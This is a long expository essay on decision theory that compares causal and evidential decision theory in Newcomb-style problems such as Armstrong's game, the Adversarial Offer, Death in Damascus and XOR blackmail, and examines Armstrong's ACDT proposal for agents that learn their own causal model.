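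A seal violates this condition because it stops a cheat from cheating. If the cheat's box starts out empty, sealing it changes the agent's expected payoff by T − qM, which is a loss of $1,000 when q = 0.002. The agent should therefore pay up to $1,000 to prevent anyone from sealing the box, although it should also pay up to $998 to find out whether there is a trapdoor.

The check itself can break the condition if the agent arranges it before Omega makes its prediction. Take an agent with q = 0.002 and an honest Omega that is 99% accurate and foresees both the check and what the agent will do about it. Without the check, the agent takes one box, and an honest Omega has probably filled it. With the check, the agent discovers that Omega is honest and takes both boxes, and Omega, having foreseen this, has probably left the opaque box empty. The check then costs the agent

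(1 − q)[(2a − 1)M − T] = 0.998 × $979,000 = $977,042

So a CDT agent should pay up to $977,042 to prevent the check if Omega hasn't yet made its prediction, and up to $998 to have it done if Omega already has.

This needn't embarrass defenders of CDT, since early and late commitments differ in value for the same reason. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says everyone agrees that someone who could decide, before the prediction, whether to consider counterfactuals should decide not to, but Newcomb's problem doesn't offer that choice.

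### How much the agent must not find out

If Omega is cheating, the agent loses nothing by finding out, because it takes one box both before and after the check. If Omega is honest, the agent gets the million only while it still wrongly suspects cheating. Any test that shows Omega is honest makes the agent go back to taking both boxes, and an accurate Omega will leave the million out as soon as it can foresee this.

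In repeated play, a CDT agent that understands this has a causal reason to stay ignorant. At q = 0.002, a free check after the prediction is worth $998 in the current round. But if there is another round, and Omega will base its next prediction on what the agent then believes, the check also costs $977,042 in that round, so the agent should refuse it. An agent at q = 0.00001 has no such reason to refuse, because it takes both boxes anyway and an accurate Omega already expects this.

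That agent may even hope for a misleading result. An honest Omega that can't predict coin tosses will still match seven in a row one time in 128. The agent's credence in cheating then rises to 0.00128, and it starts taking one box. With a 99% accurate Omega, it earns an average of $979,000 more per round by doing so, until the first miss ends its suspicion. The chance of being fooled is worth about $7,600 for each later round, compared with $9.99 for the chance of catching a real cheat. A decisive test doesn't offer this gain because it can't fool the agent.

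An agent that never finds out whether Omega is honest can still miss out on the million if its choice depends on the answer. Ahmed and Salow argue that the sound advice in "look before you leap" is to make what you do depend on the answer to a question whenever this is free, even if you never learn the answer. They imagine a bettor who programs a computer to place different bets depending on a fact that the computer can detect and the bettor can't. A Newcomb player could likewise use a machine that takes one box if Omega is cheating and both if it is honest. Once Omega has made its prediction, CDT assigns the machine the same value as the check. But an honest Omega that had foreseen the machine would have left the opaque box empty, so the player would get only a thousand dollars, despite not having known whether Omega was cheating.

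## Games in which the agent loses whenever it is predicted

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that never suspects cheating leaves with a thousand dollars, and it can argue, as Lewis did, that Omega never offered it the million. Armstrong wanted an example in which the agent's loss was harder to excuse. In his game, the agent pays Omega round after round, even though it could walk away for free at any time.

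### Armstrong's game

In each round the player says "zero", says "one" or leaves. Omega predicts which number the player will say. If the prediction is wrong, the player gains 3 and the game ends. If it is right, the player loses 1 and the game continues. If the player leaves, the game ends with no further gain or loss.

Take a single round, and let z be the agent's credence that Omega predicted "zero". An agent that is sure Omega isn't cheating thinks its own choice has no effect on the prediction, so CDT gives

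U("one") = 3z − (1 − z) = 4z − 1

U("zero") = 3(1 − z) − z = 3 − 4z

The two values always add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1. Leaving is worth 0, so CDT recommends playing, whatever the agent thinks Omega predicted.

This holds even if the agent is 99% sure that Omega will match its number. If the agent also thinks it is equally likely to say either number, its credences are as follows.

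| | Omega predicted "zero" | Omega predicted "one" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent says "zero" | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Agent says "one" | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The two cells in which the numbers match add up to 0.99. But a CDT agent evaluates saying "one" using the total for the column in which Omega predicted "zero", 0.5, and so treats winning as an even chance. An onlooker with the same credences would expect the agent to get 0.01 × 3 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.96.

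So Armstrong is right that the agent keeps playing. It would give long odds that it is about to lose, but it cannot use that belief when deciding whether to play.

### How much suspicion it takes to leave

Dagon's remedy was for the agent to conclude that Omega is cheating. A cheat would listen to the number and then produce a matching "prediction", so playing against one always loses 1. If the agent's credence in cheating is q and z is one half, a round is worth

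(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

If z is 1/2, the agent should leave once q is above 1/2. For any other z, the agent thinks it has a better than even chance against an honest Omega, so it needs to be more suspicious before leaving. At z = 0.7, the threshold for q is about 0.64.

In Newcomb's problem, a credence of 0.001 that Omega was cheating was enough, because wrongly trusting Omega lost much more than wrongly suspecting it. Here the two mistakes are equally bad, since leaving an honest Omega gives up an expected gain of 1 and staying with a cheating one loses 1.

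The higher threshold is a serious problem for an agent whose only evidence is Omega's record. If an honest Omega and a cheating one would both match every number, the record can't change the odds between them. The agent's credence in cheating can then pass 1/2 only if it thought cheating more likely than honest foresight from the start. In Newcomb's problem, the agent only had to think cheating about a thousandth as likely as honest foresight.

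The record of matches is stronger evidence of cheating if the agent expects an honest Omega to make mistakes. With prior odds of 1 to 100,000 on cheating, and honest predictors that are right 99% of the time, the odds pass even after 1,146 straight matches. The agent loses 1 each time, so by then it has lost 1,146. If the agent has no idea how accurate honest predictors are and uses the flat prior, it has to lose 100,000 times for the odds to pass even.

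The player does much better by accepting Jaynes's argument that tricks are more common than marvels. The player who gave a trick a one-in-a-million chance, ten times that of near-perfect foresight, leaves after 21 losses. The player also needn't worry that somebody has faked the record, because they personally lost every round in it. So whether the player learns to leave before losing too much depends almost entirely on whether they initially thought tricks were more common than foresight.

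### The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar game, the Adversarial Offer, that a seller can use to make money. The seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and a buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

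A box that the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller was wrong, so buying one for $1 returns 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, a loss of $0.25. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. CDT instead values each box using the buyer's unconditional credence that it contains money. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would take nothing, B1 or B2. B1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and B2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so a CDT buyer buys a box. Once he has paid, he and the seller both think the box is probably empty.

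The seller doesn't need to predict very accurately. If she is right 51% of the time about which box the buyer will take, she can put $2.02 in the box she predicts he won't take. According to CDT, the purchase is then worth one cent to the buyer, but he loses about one cent on average. People are easily that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds against human opponents.

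The buyer may suspect that the seller moves the money after he chooses. Suppose such a trick would work 75% of the time, so that it would produce the same record as her honest predictions. If she is cheating, buying a box is worth −$0.25. If she is honest, and the buyer thinks she is equally likely to have predicted either box, it is worth $0.50. With credence q in cheating, a purchase is worth

(1 − q) × $0.50 − q × $0.25 = $0.50 − $0.75q

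The buyer should walk away when q is above 2/3, meaning he thinks cheating is more than twice as likely as honest prediction. Since both hypotheses fit the record equally well, he will think this only if he already did before seeing the record.

The seller can also raise the threshold by making the offer more generous. The table assumes 75% accuracy throughout, whether she is predicting or cheating.

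| Prize in a full box | Value of buying under CDT if the seller is honest | Buyer's average result | Credence in cheating needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.20 | $0.10 | −$0.45 | 0.18 |
| $3.00 | $0.50 | −$0.25 | 0.67 |
| $3.60 | $0.80 | −$0.10 | 0.89 |
| $3.96 | $0.98 | −$0.01 | 0.99 |

At $3.96 the seller makes only a cent per sale, but a CDT buyer will keep buying until he is 99% sure that she is cheating. A seller with suspicious customers can therefore keep them by giving up some of her profit.

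Defenders of CDT sometimes reply that losing money proves little about a decision theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that for almost any pair of theories, one can construct a case in which one theory does better on average than the other. He describes a dynamic-choice case in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that no theory can do best in every problem, because a problem could reward people for using a different theory, but they object that the buyer loses money he could have kept by doing nothing.

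A causal decision theorist can still find the refusal odd. If the seller is 75% accurate about a customer who refuses, and her mistakes are split evenly between the boxes, each box contains $3 with probability 0.875. By refusing, the customer passes up an expected profit of $1.625. The two sides are then as deadlocked as they were over Newcomb's problem, except that here the causal decision theorist loses money.

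### Paying to avoid one's own choice

An average loss might be bad luck, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

When a CDT agent thinks about a choice it will make later, it treats that choice like any other uncertain event. On Monday the buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays $0.20 to avoid that loss. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

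On Monday the buyer uses what he has learned about the seller's accuracy. He needs only the 75% figure, and it makes no difference to him whether she predicts or cheats. On Tuesday he needs to know how she achieves that accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that an EDT agent would pay on Monday if it knew that it would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the purchase creates the opportunity for a certain loss.

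In Newcomb's problem, CDT agents also disagree with their earlier selves about one-boxing, but there the predictor makes its prediction between the earlier and later judgments. In the two-day sale, the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so no prediction happens between the agent's judgments on Monday and Tuesday.

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, argues that this sort of disagreement needn't be a flaw, because an agent controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like those of somebody else. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer's variation, in which the buyer's wife decides on Monday, fits this view. She shares his bank account and can't stop him from buying a box, so she sensibly pays the $0.20. This defends Monday's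 payment but gives the buyer no reason to buy a box on Tuesday.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz also sees a limit to the comparison with prisoners, because prisoners want different things, while a person's earlier and later selves care about the same total. People who all cared only about the same total could not get into that kind of trouble. He discusses a case of Gallow's that he finds more puzzling than the two-day sale. A player takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle (A to B, B to C, C to A). The predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the player to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a debt of $100 in the one before.

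If the player takes A and intends to keep it, she should expect B to hold $100, so swapping looks $40 better. If she intends to swap, she should expect A to carry the debt and B to be empty, so swapping still looks $40 better. CDT therefore recommends swapping either way, and with an infallible predictor she always loses $60. An EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even. Schwarz answers, much as Lewis does, that the arrangement favours the EDT agent, because the predictor puts a debt in the CDT agent's first box and nothing in the EDT agent's.

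Looking ahead can help a CDT agent in Armstrong's game, where it repeatedly faces the same decision. Let W be what the agent expects to get from later rounds if it loses this one. At even credences, playing now is worth

½ × 3 + ½(−1 + W) = 1 + W/2

so the agent should leave if W is below −2. An agent that expects to go on playing against a 99% accurate Omega should expect to lose 96 before it finally wins and the game ends. W is then −96, and it should leave at once. If it expects to leave in the next round, W is 0 and it should play once more. Armstrong's agent goes on losing indefinitely only if it considers one round at a time, or if it keeps believing that this round will be its last.

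The agent can learn that this belief is false. If it has resolved 20 times to leave after the next round and has played on every time, it has good evidence about what it will do in future. Once it puts the chance of playing on in each later round above about 68%, CDT recommends leaving, even if the agent doesn't suspect cheating. This works only while there are further rounds, so it offers no protection in a single-round game or in the Adversarial Offer.

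An agent that chooses only once can also be sure to lose if somebody sells it bets at the right moments. Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* uses the standard problem Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted whether a man will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo and is waiting in the city it predicted. The man thinks each city is equally likely to be the fatal one. As part of the same decision, he can buy a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. Under CDT, his chance of surviving is ½, so the bet's expected profit is ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and he buys it.

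As soon as the agent has acted, the bookie offers him 0.5 to take on a debt of 3, payable if he survives. The agent now thinks he has no chance of surviving, so he accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and he loses 0.5 whatever happens. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The bookie makes the later offer whether or not the agent took the earlier bet, so refusing that bet wouldn't have kept him from being tempted by the later one.

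Demski concludes that CDT should assign acts the same values as EDT does, at least for acts the agent might really perform. The less probable the act, the less a bookie can extract, and an act with zero probability yields nothing. One reader objected that adding a bet can change which act is best, and so change the belief the bookie meant to exploit. Demski replied that the bets can be made small enough to leave the original ranking unchanged. A loss of a millionth of a unit still makes a Dutch book, but it is hard to see why an agent should revise its decision theory to avoid so small a loss. The Adversarial Offer doesn't have this weakness, since the seller chooses the stakes.

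### Deliberating before acting

All these calculations let the agent act on its initial credence about the prediction. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2012 that CDT requires the agent to update this credence before it acts if it notices itself leaning towards an act, because that leaning is evidence of what a good predictor will have predicted.

Suppose an agent in Armstrong's game starts out 70% sure that it will say "zero", and thinks Omega is 99% accurate. Then z, the probability that Omega predicted "zero", is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. Saying "one" is worth about 1.78 and saying "zero" about 0.22, so the agent starts to lean towards "one". Once it is 90% sure of saying "one", z has fallen to 0.108 and saying "zero" is worth about 2.57, so it changes its mind again and leans back towards "zero".

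An agent that reasons like this can stop deliberating, though a reader of Demski's post wondered whether it might go on forever. When the agent is equally inclined to say either number, z is one half and both numbers are worth 1, so it has no reason to lean further either way. Leaving is still worth 0, so the agent plays, even though it predicts that it will lose. Deliberation has corrected the figures of 1.78 and 2.57, but the value of 1 is still almost 2 too high.

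The wiki page *Death in Damascus* reports a similar objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky put to Joyce in conversation. A man whose deliberation has led him to even credences can buy a $1 ticket as he chooses his city, which pays $11 if he survives. Under CDT, the purchase is worth ½ × $11 − $1 = $4.50, so he buys the ticket, although he is certain that Death has predicted him correctly.

A stricter rule would allow only ratifiable acts, meaning those that still look best once the agent is sure of doing them. No option in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. An agent who is sure of taking B1 should think the money is in B2, and vice versa. An agent who is sure of taking neither should think both boxes are probably full. The rule therefore forbids the losing purchase, but it also forbids walking away.

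Suspicion can make refusing ratifiable, but the threshold is then higher than 2/3. That figure assumed that the buyer gave no credence to the seller's having predicted a refusal. Once he is sure of refusing, buying from an honest seller looks worth $1.625, as calculated above. Buying from a cheat who succeeds 75% of the time is still worth −$0.25, so he needs a credence in cheating above 1.625/1.875, or about 0.87, to be content with refusing. If his credence is between 2/3 and 0.87, he would rather refuse while he expects to buy, but once he is sure of refusing he would rather buy.

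In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz regards ratifiability as part of any sensible version of CDT. He suggests the name "strawman CDT" for the view that an agent should act on the credences it had before deliberating, and says he knows of nobody who has defended it. Gallow replied that he had heard people defend it in conversation. He added that Brad Armendt defends a related view, on which an act is permissible at a time if it maximises expected utility by the agent's credences at that time.

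When a ratifiable act exists, whether the agent loses money can depend on how this dispute is resolved. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz works through an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Pressing a button costs $1 if a reliable predictor expected it and pays $1 if not. The player can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. A player who presses and takes the bet loses $0.50 either way. If a player is initially 70% confident that the predictor expected her to press, CDT seems to recommend pressing and then betting.

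Schwarz answers that she shouldn't stop deliberating there. If she settles on not pressing and then takes the bet, she expects to make $0.50 and has no reason to change her mind. Settling on pressing may also be stable, so Schwarz adds a rule that she should choose the best stable option. This rule prevents the loss here, but it can't do so in the Adversarial Offer, which has no stable act.

### Tossing a coin or staying undecided

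A coin that the seller can't predict removes the loss. If she expects the buyer to take one box and he lets the coin pick, he has an even chance of finding $3 and makes $0.50 on average. In Armstrong's game, an agent who flips a coin earns an average of 1 in a single round. The coin makes CDT's estimates correct, which they weren't when Omega could foresee the agent's choice.

However, CDT never gives the agent a reason to prefer the coin. At even credences, tossing a coin has the same value as choosing a box, so an agent that breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT. If the coin costs anything, CDT recommends against using it. Ahmed uses this in a counterexample in which a man can pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin decide between Damascus and Aleppo. Paying would give him an even chance of escaping Death, but CDT recommends that he not pay. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating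 Death in Damascus*, take this case as evidence that CDT considers too narrow a range of dependency hypotheses.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who tries to deter the buyer from randomising by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that he will. This can fail, because a buyer who thinks she expects a coin toss will think both boxes are empty and keep his dollar. She does better to watch for the coin and empty the boxes when she sees it. Randomising then causes a loss of about $1, so CDT recommends against it. A buyer who thinks that she can't foresee a coin toss goes back to picking a box himself.

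But this seller has shown that she can empty a closed box after the buyer starts to choose. A buyer who knows this should wonder whether she also does it when he reaches for a box, and a credence of 2/3 that she cheats no longer seems too high. The more openly she punishes the use of a coin, the easier it is for a causal decision theorist to refuse the sale on causal grounds.

In Schwarz's own reply to the Adversarial Offer, the buyer doesn't need a coin. Schwarz thinks the buyer can't rationally decide to take B1, to take B2 or to take neither, so he should stay undecided. Something other than deliberation will then settle what the buyer does, and from his point of view it works like a chance device. If the seller can't predict the outcome, the buyer has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday, and he makes a profit on average, while EDT agents make nothing.

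How well this works depends on what the predictor can foresee. Schwarz's *Dicing with death* goes through the possibilities for Ahmed's case, counting survival as 10 and death as 0. CDT here means staying undecided between the cities without buying the coin toss.

| What Death can foresee | Average result under CDT | Average result under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
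| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| How indecision ends, but not the coin | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision when Death can foresee how it ends. A man who stays undecided is then certain to die, so going to either city looks better to him than remaining undecided. This leaves him with no stable act and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz is unsure what to say about such cases. Decision theory may give no recommendation, or it may need a further rule for choosing among unstable options. In the Adversarial Offer, he thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, and that $0.20 is a reasonable price to avoid the offer for someone who expects to foolishly buy one.

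An agent can learn from its own record which row of the table it is in. If Omega has matched the agent's number a hundred times, and the agent was torn each time, then Omega has been either foreseeing how the agent's indecision ends or cheating. The agent can't conclude from this evidence that Omega predicts it well and still rely on its indecision to surprise Omega. The reply from indecision is strongest for an agent that has just met its predictor, and gets weaker with every round the agent loses. A source of randomness that the agent has not tried before may still work. But a deterministic computer program has no such source inside it, and a seller with a copy of the code can foresee everything it will do.

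### Changing the rule

Some repairs keep two-boxing and change CDT elsewhere. One is to have the agent follow on Tuesday the plan it would have chosen on Monday. Such an agent declines the Monday offer, because buying nothing is a better plan than paying $0.20. But CDT still ranks buying a box above buying nothing, because the seller has already made her prediction. The agent therefore exchanges a certain loss of $0.20 for an average loss of $0.25. The rule also doesn't help when there is only one decision.

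The rule also makes advice depend on trivial matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine somebody who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has a brain scan on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the plan dates from the person's first decision, it is made before the scan, so the rule recommends one-boxing. Without the peppermint decision, the plan would be made after the scan and the rule would recommend two-boxing.

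A more promising repair gives the agent a range of credences about the prediction instead of a single one. The agent judges each act by its worst expected value in that range. Suppose an agent in Armstrong's game lets z take every value that its leanings could produce. With a 99% accurate Omega, z runs from 0.01, when the agent is sure of saying "one", to 0.99, when it is sure of saying "zero". Saying "one" is worth 4 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.96 at worst, and saying "zero" is worth the same. Leaving is worth 0, so the agent leaves.

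The figure of −0.96 is the onlooker's estimate. Omega's accuracy sets the width of this agent's range of credences, so the agent can now use what it has learned without having to suspect cheating. In the Adversarial Offer, an accuracy of 75% makes each box worth −$0.25 at worst, so the agent doesn't buy one. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth T more at every credence in the range. It would also pay for an unpredictable coin, since choosing between the boxes by a toss is worth $0.50 whichever one is full.

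This rule has a drawback when nobody is predicting the buyer's choice. Suppose a stranger has put $3 in one of two boxes, for no reason the buyer can discover, and sells the boxes for $1 each. If the buyer's range of credences is wide and he has no coin to flip, he refuses to buy either box. If the stranger chose the box at random, a buyer who picked one on a whim would have an even chance of winning. The cautious buyer gives up that chance in exchange for protection against sellers who can predict his choice.

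The buyer also needs a reason to have a range of credences rather than a single number. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, argues that if evidence can be unspecific, an alleged counterexample to CDT fails. Borchert rejects the common assumption that decision theory deals only with the credences agents actually have, not those they ought to have. Lewis made that assumption, and on his view a buyer who settles on even credences should buy a box. Armstrong's repair leaves the agent with ordinary credences and lets it learn a causal graph in which its choice affects Omega's prediction.

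## Agents that learn their own causal model

The usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem has no arrow from the choice to the prediction. A CDT agent that is certain of this graph can see Omega predict correctly any number of times and still take both boxes. Armstrong proposed letting the agent add the missing arrow itself. He called the result ACDT, for "(a)causal decision theory", and described it as a hacked version of CDT that seems to imitate some rival theories.

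Functional decision theory (FDT), one of those rivals, tells an agent to choose the best output for its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. To do this, the agent needs a graph of everything that depends on the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say in *Functional Decision Theory* that learning such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. MacDermott and colleagues agree that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. ACDT is attractive because it promises to learn a graph from experience.

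### How ACDT works

The procedure has four steps.

1. Cut the arrows that lead into the decision, keeping any information the agent has already gained through them. CDT does this too.
2. Add possible arrows from the decision to the other variables. Each set of added arrows gives a candidate graph.
3. Compare the candidates with experience and favour the ones that predict it best.
4. Choose the act with the best expected effects according to those graphs, as CDT does.

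Armstrong takes no position on what an added arrow stands for. It could be backward causation or something more complicated, such as a predictor that has studied the agent. He admits that adding arrows may look gratuitous, but thinks cutting the arrows into the decision was gratuitous too. He also argues that we know about causation only from experience, and would think of it differently if predictors like Omega were common.

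In Newcomb's problem, the agent compares a graph that has no arrow from choice to prediction with one that has. Without the arrow, the box is full at some unknown rate that is the same for both acts. With the arrow, each act has its own unknown rate. Suppose the agent treats all rates as equally likely, tries each act n times, and finds the million every time it takes one box and never when it takes both. These results multiply the odds in favour of the arrow by

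(2n + 1)! / [(n!)² (n + 1)²]

The Bayes factor for the arrow is 1.5 after one trial of each act, 77 after five and 245 after six. If the odds start at 1 to 100,000, as they did for cheating, six trials of each act raise the agent's credence in the arrow to about 0.0024. Under the graph with the arrow, the probability that the box is full is now 7/8 after one-boxing and 1/8 after two-boxing. One-boxing gains about 0.0024 × 0.75 × $1,000,000, or $1,800, which is more than the $1,000 it gives up. The agent therefore becomes a one-boxer after 12 rounds, provided it had some reason to try one-boxing six times.

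An ACDT agent also leaves Armstrong's own game, in which it loses 1 whenever Omega matches its number. If the graph without an arrow gives each match a probability of one half, every loss doubles the odds that the arrow exists. If those odds start at 1 to 100,000, they pass even after 17 losses, and the agent leaves. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the agent can't formulate the thought "we are identical", but it can notice that the two always act alike, add an arrow, and cooperate.

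ACDT doesn't start out assuming that similar agents get similar results, so it must learn that other players' games are evidence about its own before it can learn anything from watching them.

### A common cause fits just as well

Seventeen losses is suspiciously few. The agent that weighed a cheating Omega against honest predictors with 99% accuracy started from the same odds and saw the same matches, but lost 1,146 times before leaving. ACDT learns faster because it compares the arrow with a much weaker alternative hypothesis.

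If Omega is honest, the agent's character causes both the choice and the prediction. Suppose Omega is 99% accurate and the agent takes one box half the time. The table shows the probability of each result under this common-cause graph, under the same graph after step 1 cuts the arrow from character to choice, and under a graph with an arrow from choice to prediction.

| Result | Common cause | Common cause after the cut | Added arrow |
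|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.495 |

The intact common-cause graph and the graph with an added arrow from choice to prediction give every result the same probability, so no record can be evidence for one over the other. MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem both ways. They explain that the arrow is acceptable in a diagram that only has to represent correlations, but that reading it as a causal claim is a mistake.

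Matches raise the odds of the added arrow over the common cause only if the agent cuts the common-cause graph before scoring it. Each match then multiplies those odds by 0.495/0.25, or 1.98. An agent that chose by tossing a coin Omega couldn't foresee would get the same factor when testing for a cheat whose trick works 99% of the time. ACDT treats its ordinary choices as if they were coin tosses, so it counts the matches as experimental evidence even though it never randomized its choices.

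There is a respectable argument for treating one's own acts this way. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a learner that has watched an expert choose between two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always finds it. The learner then picks a box at random. If it treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, whichever box it picked. Let θ be the prize's location, a the act and o what the learner finds. Treating the act as an observation gives

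P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

while treating it as an intervention gives

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence the act itself provides about the prize's location. This omission is right for the learner, because the location influenced the expert's choice but not the learner's.

The argument doesn't apply to an honest Omega. In that case, the agent's character caused its past choices and Omega read that character, so the arrow that ACDT cuts represents a real influence in every recorded round. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends CDT to repeated decisions without cutting this arrow for past acts. Its agent treats those acts as evidence about hidden facts and intervenes only on its current act. An agent that scored its graphs this way would find no evidence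 favoring the added arrow over the common cause.

An agent can learn a causal model from its own acts if they are real interventions. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that doesn't know how the variables around it are connected. In each period it intervenes on some of them, partly observes the effects and updates its beliefs. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that in Newcomb's problem, estimating what an act causes requires randomised trials that the predictor could not have foreseen.

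An agent's ordinary choices may include no such trials. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz considers an Omega that errs only because it reads the agent's character imperfectly. The character fully determines the choice, so nothing ever sets the choice independently of the character. The agent still has a real decision to make, but its past decisions lack the property that ACDT's scoring assumes.

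If the ACDT agent started tossing coins that an honest Omega couldn't foresee, it would have to give up its arrow or limit the arrow to choices made without a coin. One commenter on Armstrong's proposal worried that an agent that had learned the arrow might waste a lot of effort searching for the physical link, but thought this wouldn't matter in the long run.

### Where the change to CDT lies

ACDT and CDT have the same rule for choosing, and both can use Bayes' theorem, but they differ in step 3. A CDT agent cuts the arrow from character to choice to evaluate an act it hasn't yet performed, and it can still believe that the arrow was there in the past. An ACDT agent uses the cut graph to explain the past, finds that it fits badly, and compensates by adding an arrow out of the choice.

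Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between CDT and EDT depends on whether a decision counts as an intervention. On their view, as Stern summarises it in *Decision and Intervention* (2019), a single rule gives CDT's advice to agents who think of themselves as intervening and EDT's advice to agents who don't. The ACDT agent thinks of itself as intervening, but it attributes the whole correlation to its interventions, so in Newcomb's problem it ends up with EDT's values.

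Everitt and his co-authors show how easily a modelling decision can have this effect. Suppose Omega is 99% accurate and the box is full half the time. If the model treats "full" and "empty" as hidden states, CDT assigns $500,000 to one-boxing and $501,000 to two-boxing. The modeller can instead merge the two states into one and treat the box's contents as a random result of the act. Every observable probability stays the same, but CDT now assigns $990,000 to one-boxing and $11,000 to two-boxing. They conclude that the modeller must decide what counts as a hidden state, and that there is not yet a general principle for deciding this.

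Step 4 also needs care when the agent is unsure which graph is right. Schwarz, developing a point of Stern's, imagines an agent that gives equal credence to two hypotheses. An intervention and an outcome each have probability 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second. Neither hypothesis connects the intervention to the outcome, yet learning of the intervention raises the agent's credence in the outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because the intervention is evidence for the first hypothesis. An ACDT agent that updated on its own choice in this way would act on a spurious correlation. It can avoid this by weighting each graph by its credence in that graph before the choice, as Lewis's formula does.

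### XOR blackmail

An agent that can add arrows anywhere in its causal model may add harmful ones. Armstrong tested his proposal on XOR blackmail, a case that EDT is often thought to get wrong. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for "exactly one of the two". Soares and Fallenstein had described an earlier version with a possible scandal in place of the termites.

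Once the letter arrives, paying means that there are no termites, so EDT assigns −$1,000 to paying and −$1,000,000 to refusing, and recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't remove termites. If the predictor is never wrong and termites turn up in one year in a hundred, the two policies have these average results over a century.

| | Letters received | Years with termites | Total cost |
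|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 99 | 1 | $1,099,000 |
| Always refuses | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Paying changes how often the letter comes but has no effect on the termites. According to Armstrong, an ACDT agent that faces enough such problems will learn this, because its predictions will improve if its causal model includes an arrow from payment to letter, but not if it includes one from payment to termites. The agent will then refuse to pay.

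Whether the agent learns the right causal model depends on which years it counts. In years with a letter, the house is sound whenever the agent pays and has termites whenever it refuses, so an arrow from payment to termites fits the data perfectly. To discover that the arrow is wrong, the agent must also count the years without a letter. It had nothing to pay or refuse in those years, so it has to record what it would have done.

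Even with the right graph, the order of the calculation matters. Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT's formula so that the agent conditions on its observations together with the intervention. This is harmless as long as no observation depends on the act, but in ACDT's graph the letter depends on the payment. If the agent sets the act to "pay" and then conditions on having received the letter, it concludes that there are no termites, and it pays for the same reason EDT does. To refuse, it must first update on the letter and then calculate what paying would change while holding the termites fixed.

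Armstrong considered a stricter version of the agent. After cutting the arrows into its decision, it could add arrows from the decision only to the variables those arrows came from. These would be the letter and the agent's decision algorithm, so the agent could never connect its payment to the termites and would always refuse to pay. He decided against this version because the algorithm is a logical object that might not exist in physical reality, and he wanted the agent to be able to model more kinds of world.

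### Counterfactual mugging

An ACDT agent doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging, though agents using some rival theories do. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for, say, $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. But when Omega asks for the money, the coin has already landed tails, and paying only loses $100.

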